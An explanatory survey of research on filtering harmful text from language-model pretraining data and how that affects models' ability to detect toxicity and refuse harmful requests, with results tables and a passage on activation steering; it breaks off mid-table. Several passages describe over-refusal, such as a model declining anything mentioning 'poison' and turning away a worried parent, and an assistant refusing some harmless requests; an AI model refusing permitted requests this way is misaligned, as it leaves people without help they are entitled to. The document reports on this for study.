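# Filtering harmful pretraining data and the loss of models' ability to recognize and refuse harm

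## What pretraining filters remove and what refusal depends on

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted text from the corpus on which a large language model first trains. Developers have long filtered out slurs, insults and pornography, and some now also filter out text that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A model that never trained on such text should be less likely to reproduce it. But an assistant also has to recognize and refuse harmful requests, and it may not do either well if developers have removed harmful text from its pretraining data.

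### From web text to an assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, using an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Nobody labels the passages as true or false, or as fit to repeat. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a chemistry lecture or a racist rant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on sample requests paired with good answers. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training strengthens the tendencies that produced the high-scoring ones. Refusal training is part of post-training. Its purpose, according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), is to let a model selectively decline inappropriate or unsupported requests "rather than complying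 indiscriminately".

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining the Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, then running a two-stage "midtraining" phase on data with checkable answers, and finally post-training the model by reinforcement learning on more than 100 million generated attempts at tasks. A pretraining filter acts before the model is taught to refuse anything. If the filter damages refusal, it does so indirectly, by changing the concepts that refusal training builds on.

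### How a filter decides

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers usually remove low-quality pages first, then duplicates, then toxic text, meaning language rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and sorts the methods for keeping harmful text out into eight kinds. Some methods filter by source without examining the text, by accepting only trusted sources such as Wikipedia or blocking a list of web addresses. A word list removes anything that contains a listed term. A toxicity classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, gives each piece of text a score. The reports for ten of the surveyed models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention harm filtering, so outsiders cannot tell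 from them how much toxic text the models trained on.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a CBRN filter at the AI company Anthropic. A classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developers remove those that score above a threshold and pretrain on the rest. The hard part is choosing the threshold. Suppose that 20 pages out of 1,000 explain how to poison someone. With the threshold at 0.9, the filter removes 15 pages, 12 of them harmful. Its precision, the share of removed pages that are harmful, is 12/15 or 80%. Its recall, the share of harmful pages that it removes, is 12/20 or 60%. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removes 60 pages, including 19 of the 20 harmful ones, so recall rises to 95% while precision falls to 32%. It still misses one harmful page, and it also removes 41 harmless ones, perhaps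 including a toxicology lecture and some advice for dog owners.

The developer also chooses how much text to remove at a time. Document filtering removes whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filter single tokens, hiding only those that belong to the forget domain (the subject the developer wants to keep out of the model). A history of the First World War can then stay in the corpus without its paragraph on how to make poison gas.

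Real filters both flag harmless text and miss harmful text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The flagged sentences included a reviewer's praise for a drag queen character. Two annotators judged a subset of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the everyday error rate, since the team deliberately oversampled sentences on which automated systems disagreed, but it shows how much harmless text a list of slurs or sexual terms can flag. The team also ran three guardrail models, classifiers that normally check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, over 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. One of the three, Llama-Guard, assigned 6.7% of the sentences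 it marked unsafe to the category of indiscriminate weapons. Guardrails also make mistakes, so these are not confirmed misses, but none of the four filters was designed to detect content about weapons.

### Filtering for manner and filtering for knowledge

A toxicity filter flags text based on how it is worded, so it does not catch a calm paragraph on nerve agents. A CBRN filter should remove that paragraph because it screens for subject matter.

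Filtering abusive text and filtering dangerous knowledge also leave different gaps. The words of an insult appear in novels, court reports and dictionaries, so a model trained without abusive forum threads still learns nearly all the vocabulary of abuse, but from fewer examples of people using it on each other. Knowledge of a poison consists of particular facts, such as which part of a plant is toxic and at what dose, and a model can't learn these if a filter removes every page that states them. In practice, filters are never that precise. Chen and colleagues point out that general science is dual-use, helping both legitimate and malicious chemists, and they leave open how precisely a filter can separate harmful knowledge from legitimate knowledge.

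Filters for manner also vary greatly in strength. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining uses simple rules that remove only a little harmful text, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity. When Stranisci and Hardmeier compared methods on the same web sample, a well-known list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women, while Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed 0.13%. Two corpora described as "filtered for toxicity" can therefore be quite different.

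### Knowing, producing, recognizing, declining

When a user politely asks an assistant which garden plant would kill a neighbour's dog without the vet noticing, four separate abilities affect how the assistant responds.

*Knowing* means having enough toxicology knowledge to answer an exam question about the plant correctly. *Producing* means writing out the answer. *Recognizing* means correctly classifying the message as a request for help with harm, for instance when someone shows the model the message and asks whether it is dangerous. *Declining* means refusing to help when a user sends the message as a request.

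A model can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A well-trained assistant knows which plant is poisonous and declines to name it. A badly trained one declines whenever the word "poison" appears, without recognizing whether the request is harmful, and so turns away a parent whose toddler has just eaten some berries. A model can also produce an answer without knowing the correct one, by confidently naming the wrong plant.

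The least intuitive gap is between recognizing harm and refusing, and there is evidence for it inside models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. Some harmful requests that the model answered still fell in the harmful cluster at the earlier position, so a model can register the dog question as harmful and answer it anyway.

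A filter can affect the four abilities differently. Removing toxicology from the corpus should reduce what a model knows about the subject, and so its ability to answer toxicology questions correctly. The model may still recognize the dog question as harmful almost as well as before, because the crime fiction left in the corpus can teach it that "without the vet noticing" signals bad intent. A toxicity filter leaves the toxicology in place, so any damage would appear in other tasks, such as telling a moderator whether a sarcastic comment is an insult. Wang and colleagues cite a similar warning from Longpre and colleagues, who reported that toxicity filtering reduces some of a model's ability to identify toxic text. Models learn to refuse during post-training, and it is still an open question how well that works when filtering has left a gap in the base model.

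### Two opposed predictions

Rathi and Radford worry that a model might need to "know" the material that filtering removes in order to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. They credit this idea to a blog post by J. Wu, *Filtering vs finetuning* (15 May 2021), which is about racist text and does not mention weapons. Wu proposes keeping racist documents in the corpus and treating pretraining as "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning as "learning behavior". In an analogy Wu calls very imperfect, parents who want to raise an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it rather than simply shelter the child from it.

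The post supports the later claim less directly than the citation suggests. Wu wants a model asked for an essay with a racist thesis to argue against the thesis, and knowing what racists say plainly helps with that. Refusing requires much less of this knowledge. Wu's main complaint is also a different one, that filtering will become less effective as models improve, because a capable model can infer the intent behind a racist essay even if it saw nothing similar in pretraining. If that is right, the same model could presumably infer the intent well enough to object to it, which should somewhat reassure people who filter. But a model is far more likely to manage this inference for a racist essay, which it can assemble from ordinary language and prejudice, than to recognize a lethal dose.

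Leahy and Biderman (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Aligning AI to Human Values*, wrote that a model which becomes dangerous through mere exposure to unethical content is "broken at its core", so hiding the content treats only a symptom. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) explains the prediction by proposing that toxic text in pretraining helps a model form internal representations of bad outputs, which later training can use to steer the model away from such outputs. Work on the internals of refusal makes this plausible. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports that strengthening an internal feature for "infectious disease" in a small Google model was enough to make it refuse a laboratory question it normally answered. If refusal depends on concepts like that one, a filter that stops the concept from forming could leave refusal training without a representation it needs.

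The opposing prediction is that a model without the knowledge has little to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, argues that refusal training and input filters only suppress knowledge the model still has. The many known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal) show that this suppression is fragile. Input filters also don't help once people can download the model and run it themselves. An ignorant model that fails to refuse the dog question gives a useless answer, which is enough to prevent misuse.

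Rathi and Radford also argue that once a developer has filtered out a subject, refusal training only has to teach the model to tell tokens it trained on from tokens it did not. This is easier than telling toxic text from non-toxic text, because a toxic sentence uses familiar words in a new way. If the argument holds, the two predictions can both be true, one for filters that remove a manner of writing and the other for filters that remove knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* takes a similar position, favouring exposure to toxic text while accepting that strict filtering can keep a model ignorant of chosen technical topics.

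Relying on a model's ignorance has two obvious problems. First, a user can paste the missing facts into the prompt, and the model then needs to recognize what it is being asked to do with them. Second, unfamiliarity is a crude signal of harm. A harmless subject that is rare in the corpus may look just like one that was filtered out, so a model that refuses unfamiliar requests will refuse many that it should answer.

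### How researchers measure these abilities

*Classification accuracy* measures recognition as the share of texts that a model labels correctly, for example as toxic or not. It means little unless you know how many texts belong to each category. If 5% of comments are toxic, a model that labels every comment harmless is 95% accurate.

*Probe accuracy* measures recognition in a model's activations rather than its outputs. A linear probe takes the activations *h* at some layer, multiplies them by fitted weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and predicts "toxic" if *w · h + b* is above zero. High accuracy on new examples means that the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text can be read from the activations. It does not show that the model uses this distinction, so the model may still label texts badly or answer every harmful request.

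*Attack success rate* is the fraction of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Plain requests and requests wrapped in a jailbreak give very different rates. Researchers also measure the rate again after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, because this can weaken refusal. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, for example, uses school mathematics problems. For filtered models, the rate may not distinguish ignorance from refusal, depending on how answers are graded. If a model asked how to kill a dog names a harmless plant, one grader will record a harmful answer because the model tried to help, while another will record a safe one, as if the model had refused, because the advice would fail.

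*Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. It has to be reported alongside the attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Reflection AI reports the complements of these two rates for Beam. The model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, so it may have refused up to 18.5% of harmless requests.

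## Tests of toxicity detection after toxic text is filtered out

Researchers first studied toxicity filtering as a way to make models less abusive, so the early studies mostly examined what models wrote. Of the four teams that tested methods of this kind in 2020 and 2021, only one also checked whether a model trained on filtered text could still tell toxic text from harmless text, and it reported a single comparison. A much more thorough test followed in 2023.

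### Early studies of toxic output

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had language models complete each one 25 times, and scored the completions for toxicity with Perspective. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic completion for 48% of the harmless openings. Further training on non-toxic documents cut this to 23%. The main experiments measure how often models produce toxic text and do not test whether they recognize it.

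Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short "trigger phrases" expressing racist or jingoistic views and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow the opening of each document in the pretraining data. They removed documents where a phrase was a likely continuation, because those documents probably expressed similar views. Models trained on the remaining 96.3% of the corpus wrote less toxic text. Ngo and colleagues tested these models on general language benchmarks but not on detecting toxicity.

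They did have eleven colleagues label a sample of documents, and the labels are indirectly relevant to detection. Of the documents the method selected for removal, 9.43% were harmful, and another 5.86% explained harmful views or argued against them. An essay on why a slogan is racist probably teaches a model more about recognizing racism than the slogan alone does, so a filter that removes both may do extra damage to detection.

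In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a model recognizes toxicity after toxic text is filtered from its training data. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large corpus of cleaned web pages, and further copies on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. They then fitted linear probes to detect toxicity from the final layers of the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the filtered one.

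The drop in detection is small given how much worse the filtered model had become at predicting toxic text. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic. General weakness does not explain the difference. A much smaller model (417 million parameters) trained on all of C4 did slightly worse than the filtered model on the least toxic documents, with a loss of 2.55 against 2.47, but far better on the most toxic ones, with 2.91 against 3.52.

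Even the small drop in F1 may not be due to the removal of toxic text. Welbl and colleagues did not fit a probe to a model trained on a random 22% of C4, and that probe might also have scored 0.73.

### Dialects and minority groups

The early studies cover another side effect in much more detail. Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text by or about minorities, so filters that use them remove it too. In Welbl and colleagues' data, Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, but only 15.4% of tweets in White-Aligned English, the researchers' term for the comparison dialect. After filtering, the model's loss rose more on the tweets in African American English. It also rose more on sentences about actresses than on sentences about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both almost equally well. Among the ethnic groups compared, loss rose most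 on text about Hispanic Americans.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar losses without filtering the pretraining data. They either fine-tuned an already trained GPT-2 on non-toxic comments or steered its output with a toxicity classifier. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity (another measure of poor prediction) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

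Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data used to train the classifiers. Annotators who do not know African American English misjudge it as toxic, and because so much abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in comments that really are toxic. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or the word as a sign of toxicity. Gehman and colleagues had already warned that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors.

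The damage depends heavily on the filter. In the comparison by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. The profanity-check classifier removed far fewer sentences, but the imbalance was proportionally greater, at 0.89% for women and 0.21% for men. Perspective's removal rates for the two groups were almost equal. That result concerns sentences that name well-known people, so it does not rule out Perspective's bias against dialect.

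A content moderator needs to distinguish an insult from the same word used between friends, and a model that has seen little African American English might do this badly. Xu et al. and Welbl et al. measured only how well models predict and continue text in this dialect, not whether they can tell these uses apart.

### How the 2023 experiments worked

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both toxicity detection and toxic output. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources, quality or toxicity of the training data. For the toxicity experiments they used C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, research papers, code and web pages.

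Perspective scored every document from 0 to 1, and the team removed those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried a filter based on a public list of obscene words. On C4 they added an inverse filter that removed the *least* toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

Toxicity thresholds from different studies are not directly comparable. Longpre and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3 removed 39% of C4, while Welbl and colleagues' stricter cut-off of 0.2 removed only 15%. This is probably partly because Welbl and colleagues used the standard version of C4, which already excludes pages containing words from the obscenity list. Longpre and colleagues left those pages in, so their unfiltered models were trained on more abusive text.

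To test detection, the researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on labelled examples and scored it on new ones from the same dataset. The datasets were Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies; Toxigen, which covers subtle hostility to minority groups; and DynaHate, which contains examples people wrote to fool a classifier. For DynaHate, they used the test sets from the third and fourth rounds.

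The detection scores are AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) multiplied by 100, not accuracies. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50, and a perfect ranking would score 100.

To measure toxic output, the team had the pretrained models complete prompts without fine-tuning and scored the completions with Perspective. They used toxic and non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and a third set that mentions gender, race and religion.

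The table gives the results for every toxicity filter. The last two columns show the average percentage change from the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. Higher is better for detection, and lower is better for toxic output.

| Corpus and filter | Data kept (%) | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Change in detection (%) | Change in toxic output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
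| Pile, unfiltered | 100.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pile, threshold 0.95 | 99.1 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Pile, threshold 0.9 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 83.7 | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Pile, threshold 0.7 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 82.7 | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Pile, threshold 0.5 | 80.7 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Pile, threshold 0.3 | 60.1 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 | −2.7 | −31.1 |
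| Pile, word list | 70.7 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 82.4 | −1.6 | −28.0 |
| C4, inverse filter | 92.2 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| C4, unfiltered | 100.0 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C4, threshold 0.95 | 97.7 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| C4, threshold 0.9 | 94.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| C4, threshold 0.7 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
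| C4, threshold 0.5 | 75.8 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| C4, threshold 0.3 | 60.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| C4, word list | 78.6 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8 | −25.6 |

### Where the loss appears

Detection fell most in the C4 model with the threshold at 0.3. Its score dropped by 2.0% on Social Bias Frames (from 91.2 to 89.4), 1.0% on Toxigen (91.1 to 90.2), 7.8% on DynaHate round 3 (89.0 to 82.1) and 10.2% on round 4 (84.2 to 75.6). The mean change is −5.2%, and the two DynaHate sets account for about 86% of it.

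On DynaHate round 4, filtering lowered AUC by only 10% but raised the error rate by about half. The unfiltered model ranked a harmless text above a toxic one in 15.8% of pairs, and the filtered model did so in 24.4%. On Toxigen, the rate rose only from 8.9% to 9.8%. The filtered model could still recognize most toxic text, but it more often misjudged abuse that people had deliberately disguised.

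The headline figure comes from one model, though. The Pile model with the same threshold was trained on almost the same share of its corpus, and its detection fell by only 2.7%. It lost 2.8 points on DynaHate round 4, where the C4 model lost 8.6. Filters with thresholds from 0.95 to 0.5 reduced detection by between 0.5% and 1.8% on either corpus.

Toxic output fell much further than detection. For the C4 model at 0.3, the share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 84.6% to 55.0%, and for non-toxic prompts it fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. The drop averaged 52.1% across all three tests. Perspective both filtered the data and graded the output, so some of this drop could reflect the classifier's biases. But Welbl and colleagues found that human raters also judged their filtered models less toxic, and that after strong filtering, most completions Perspective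 scored as very toxic were false positives.

### Less text or less toxic text?

A strict filter removes a lot of text, and models generally get worse when trained on less text. Longpre and colleagues report the same training length for all the 1.5-billion-parameter models, about 185 billion tokens, so stricter filtering meant training on fewer distinct documents, each repeated more often on average.

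The amount of text removed cannot be the whole explanation, because other filters removed more without harming detection. Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, which keeps documents that resemble Wikipedia and books. Its strictest setting kept 45.6% of C4, and detection rose by 1.8%. In two other quality experiments that each kept 73.3% of the corpus, removing the lowest-quality text improved detection by 1.2%, while removing the highest-quality text reduced it by 0.9%.

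Removing whole sources from the Pile gave a similar result. Detection fell by 1.3% without books and by 1.5% without OpenWeb, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. Each makes up 6.9% of the corpus. Removing research papers, 12.9% of the corpus, had no effect on the average, and removing code, 19.1% of the corpus, raised detection by 0.2%. Books and web pages also contain the most toxic text in the Pile, so Longpre and colleagues see a trade-off in which the data that improves detection also makes output more toxic.

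These comparisons show that the kind of text matters more than the amount, but they don't show that toxicity is what matters, because books and web pages are also varied and well written. Longpre and colleagues found that more toxic documents tend to score higher on text quality, so a toxicity filter also removes a good deal of decent prose.

Results on question answering, which has little to do with toxicity, also suggest that much of the change in detection could be a change in general ability. With the C4 threshold at 0.5, question answering fell by 2.0%, about as much as detection. Only at 0.3 did detection fall clearly more, by 5.2% compared with 2.7%. The inverse filter, which gave the best detection scores among the toxicity experiments, also improved question answering by 1.7%. Removing books or OpenWeb hurt question answering too. The percentages are only roughly comparable because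 the two kinds of score use different scales.

General ability does not fully explain the detection results either. The mildest quality filter improved question answering by 2.5% and left detection almost unchanged. The strictest improved question answering by only 0.7% but detection by 1.8%. Quality filtering also made output more toxic, perhaps because the documents it kept contained a higher proportion of abuse. If so, the gain in detection fits the view that models learn to recognize toxic text by training on it.

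Settling this would require a control that removes the same amount of non-toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes such a control but measures social bias rather than detection. The researchers trained one model on a small corpus without its toxic or hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the total, and another on the same corpus with an equal number of non-toxic sentences removed instead. Both models lost the same small amount of general performance, but bias fell much more in the model trained without toxic text. Adding a detection test to this design would separate the effect of losing toxic text from the effect of losing text in general, which Longpre and colleagues' filters do not.

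### How much of the effect is noise?

Training the same model twice with different random seeds usually gives slightly different scores. Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, because of the cost, so the size of this variation is unknown. They give confidence intervals for only one of the toxic-output tests and for none of the detection scores.

Longpre and colleagues report scores for the unfiltered C4 model twice, once as the baseline for the toxicity filters and once as the baseline for the quality filters, and the scores differ. The model scores 91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames, and 89.0 and 87.4 on DynaHate round 3. They give no reason for the differences. The toxic-output scores, which involve no fine-tuning, are close in both places, so perhaps the team fine-tuned one pretrained model twice. The 1.9-point difference between two supposedly identical baselines on Social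 Bias Frames is larger than the 1.8 points by which the strictest filter lowered the score on that test, so single scores in the table deserve little weight.

The two baselines differ less on average than on some individual tests, scoring 88.9 and 88.8 over the four tests. On this average, the C4 model at 0.3 scores 5.2% below the first baseline and 5.1% below the second, while the inverse filter scores 1.4% above the first and 1.5% above the second. On Social Bias Frames, however, the inverse filter's advantage is 2.0 points over the first baseline but only 0.1 over the second.

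The order of the results is also hard to attribute to chance. On both corpora, average detection falls at every step from the unfiltered model to the threshold of 0.3. If only random variation separated the six models, they would fall into that exact order on a given corpus once in 720 times. This is good evidence that stricter filtering reduces detection, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is at any one threshold. The C4 model at 0.3, in particular, could still have scored unusually low by chance.

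### From classifiers to assistants

Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve a model's ability to detect toxicity during pretraining and reduce toxic output by other means, such as later training. This makes sense for a moderation model. For a general assistant, filtering may be worthwhile, since a threshold of 0.9 cut toxic output by about 9% and detection by less than 1%. A developer could also filter the assistant's data and use a separate, unfiltered model for moderation.

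The experiments do not show how filtering affects refusal. None of the 28 models was an assistant or had any refusal training. The models were tested on whether they could tell if a statement was toxic, while an assistant has to judge requests, which can be polite and still harmful. A request for "a funny birthday poem about Dave's stammer" contains no abusive language, and a model could score well on DynaHate and still write the poem.

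Fine-tuning also makes the results harder to generalize. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on each detection dataset, in batches of 128 labelled examples, so the table shows the loss in detection performance that remained after extensive training. A filtered model asked about a comment without this training might do considerably worse. Longpre and colleagues expect their findings to hold for models that work from a prompt alone, but they did not test this. Refusal training includes harmful requests, so it might restore some of the lost ability.

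The findings may also not hold for larger models, because both Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues worked with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than a current assistant. A larger model might infer what abuse looks like from the court reports and novels that survive a filter. Or it might learn more from rare abusive pages and so lose more without them. Repeating the C4 experiment with a larger model, and with several runs at each threshold, would help decide between these possibilities.

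*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that a finished chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, became better at detecting implicit hate speech in tweets after researchers trained it to produce less toxic text, without changing its pretraining. This suggests that a model already trained on unfiltered text can become less toxic without getting worse at recognizing toxicity. But the training used 20,000 prompts from Toxigen, so it also gave the model more examples of subtle hostility, whereas a pretraining filter would remove such examples. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes the reverse of filtering, adding text from the abusive forum 4chan to the pretraining data, and includes a Toxigen test that uses four worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

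## Adding toxic text back: internal representations and steering

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 conference paper, Kenneth Li and three Harvard colleagues trained models on clean web text mixed with abuse from 4chan. They expected these models to write more toxic text at first, but also to form a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which developers could then use to suppress toxic output. On this view, a model should be judged by how toxic it remains after developers have tried to correct it.

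### Features that share directions

Researchers often picture a concept, or *feature*, as a direction in the space of a model's activations. If a layer computes 1,000 numbers for each token, those numbers place the token in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a shift in one direction might mean the text is more formal or more hostile. This space has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model uses more features than that, some of them must overlap. Overlapping features interfere, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too.

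In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this overlap, which they call superposition, in tiny networks. In one experiment, a network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five were equally common, it spaced them like the corners of a regular pentagon. The other features moved away from one feature when the researchers made it more common, and toward it when they made it rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it. The researchers warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

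If it carries over, a strict toxicity filter could leave the model's direction for toxicity overlapping with its directions for more common things, such as slang or talk about religion. Steering the model away from toxicity would then also make it worse at handling those topics.

### Measuring entanglement

The Harvard team defined the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature. Let *v*ᵢ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature *i*. The entanglement of *i* is the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*, where the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value makes opposite directions count as fully entangled, since a push away from one is a push towards the other.

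With *N* features in *M* dimensions, and *N* larger than *M*, some overlap is unavoidable. A result called the Welch bound states that the most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

For three features in a plane, this gives √(1/4), or 0.5, which is what even spacing achieves. For 12 features in four dimensions, it gives √(8/44), or about 0.43. A single feature can fall below the bound only if others are crowded more tightly together.

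The team then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on data from three generators. Each generator cycled through the same four symbols by its own rule and could produce four distinct sequences, so the network had to represent 12 features in activations with only four dimensions. The team varied how much data one generator contributed and trained the network ten times on each mixture.

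Features with a full share of the data had an entanglement of about 0.8, far above the theoretical minimum. Features from the under-represented generator started out more entangled, but their entanglement dropped sharply as their share of the data grew, approaching the average for the other features.

This supports the idea that rarity makes a feature harder to isolate. But the 12 sequences were unrelated by design, whereas toxic text often also contains anger, slang and politics. Elhage and colleagues found that networks arrange features differently when those features tend to occur together, so a network may not represent toxicity the way it represents a rare sequence of symbols.

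### Models trained with 4chan text

For the main experiment, the team pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4 for every version and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from none up to 25%, so the total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

All the models trained on the same amount of clean text from C4, so those with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall. The team compared general knowledge at equal token counts and found little difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects where guessing scores about 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, and 31.4% with 25%.

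To test detection, the team showed each model four worked examples and asked it to say "yes" or "no" when asked if a text from Toxigen was toxic. Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan text rose. This supports Longpre and colleagues' expectation that their findings would hold for models working from a prompt alone.

The team also looked for toxicity in the activations by fitting a separate linear probe to each attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) on 8,960 Toxigen texts. Average probe accuracy was higher in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in one trained on C4 alone (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points, so the average gain is about one point. The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the heads with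 the highest accuracy.

The p-value overstates the evidence for this result. The test compares many heads from two models, and heads within a model are not independent because they come from the same training run. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds might also differ by a point. Repeating the comparison across several pairs of models would show whether the 4chan text caused the difference.

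A good probe also doesn't guarantee good steering. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), simple steering can fail even when a concept is present in the activations, if the direction that separates it does not line up with the model's output. The Harvard team did check which tokens lay closest to the toxicity direction, and judged about six of the nearest 50 to be toxic in the C4 model and 11 in the 4chan model. But the 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews" as well as "stupid" and "worst", so its toxicity direction may partly track which group a text mentions, much as toxicity classifiers do.

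### Steering away from toxicity

Inference-time intervention changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful. They fitted a probe to each attention head to separate true answers from false ones, and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, they found a direction *θ* pointing from false towards true and calculated *σ*, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. As the model generated each token, they added *α* × *σ* × *θ* to the output of each selected head, where *α* sets how strong the intervention is.

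This steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a small assistant model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test of common misconceptions. Steering too strongly made answers less helpful, so the strength has to balance truthfulness against helpfulness.

To reduce toxicity, the Harvard team steered 30 heads at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. A strength of 12 shifts a head's activations by 12 standard deviations, which is probably far outside the range that ordinary text produces.

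They compared steering with three other corrections: a prompt telling the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Perspective scored the models' completions of 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts* on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much each correction damaged the model's general ability to predict language. Lower is better in every column.

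| Pretraining data | Correction | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Clean | Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
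| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
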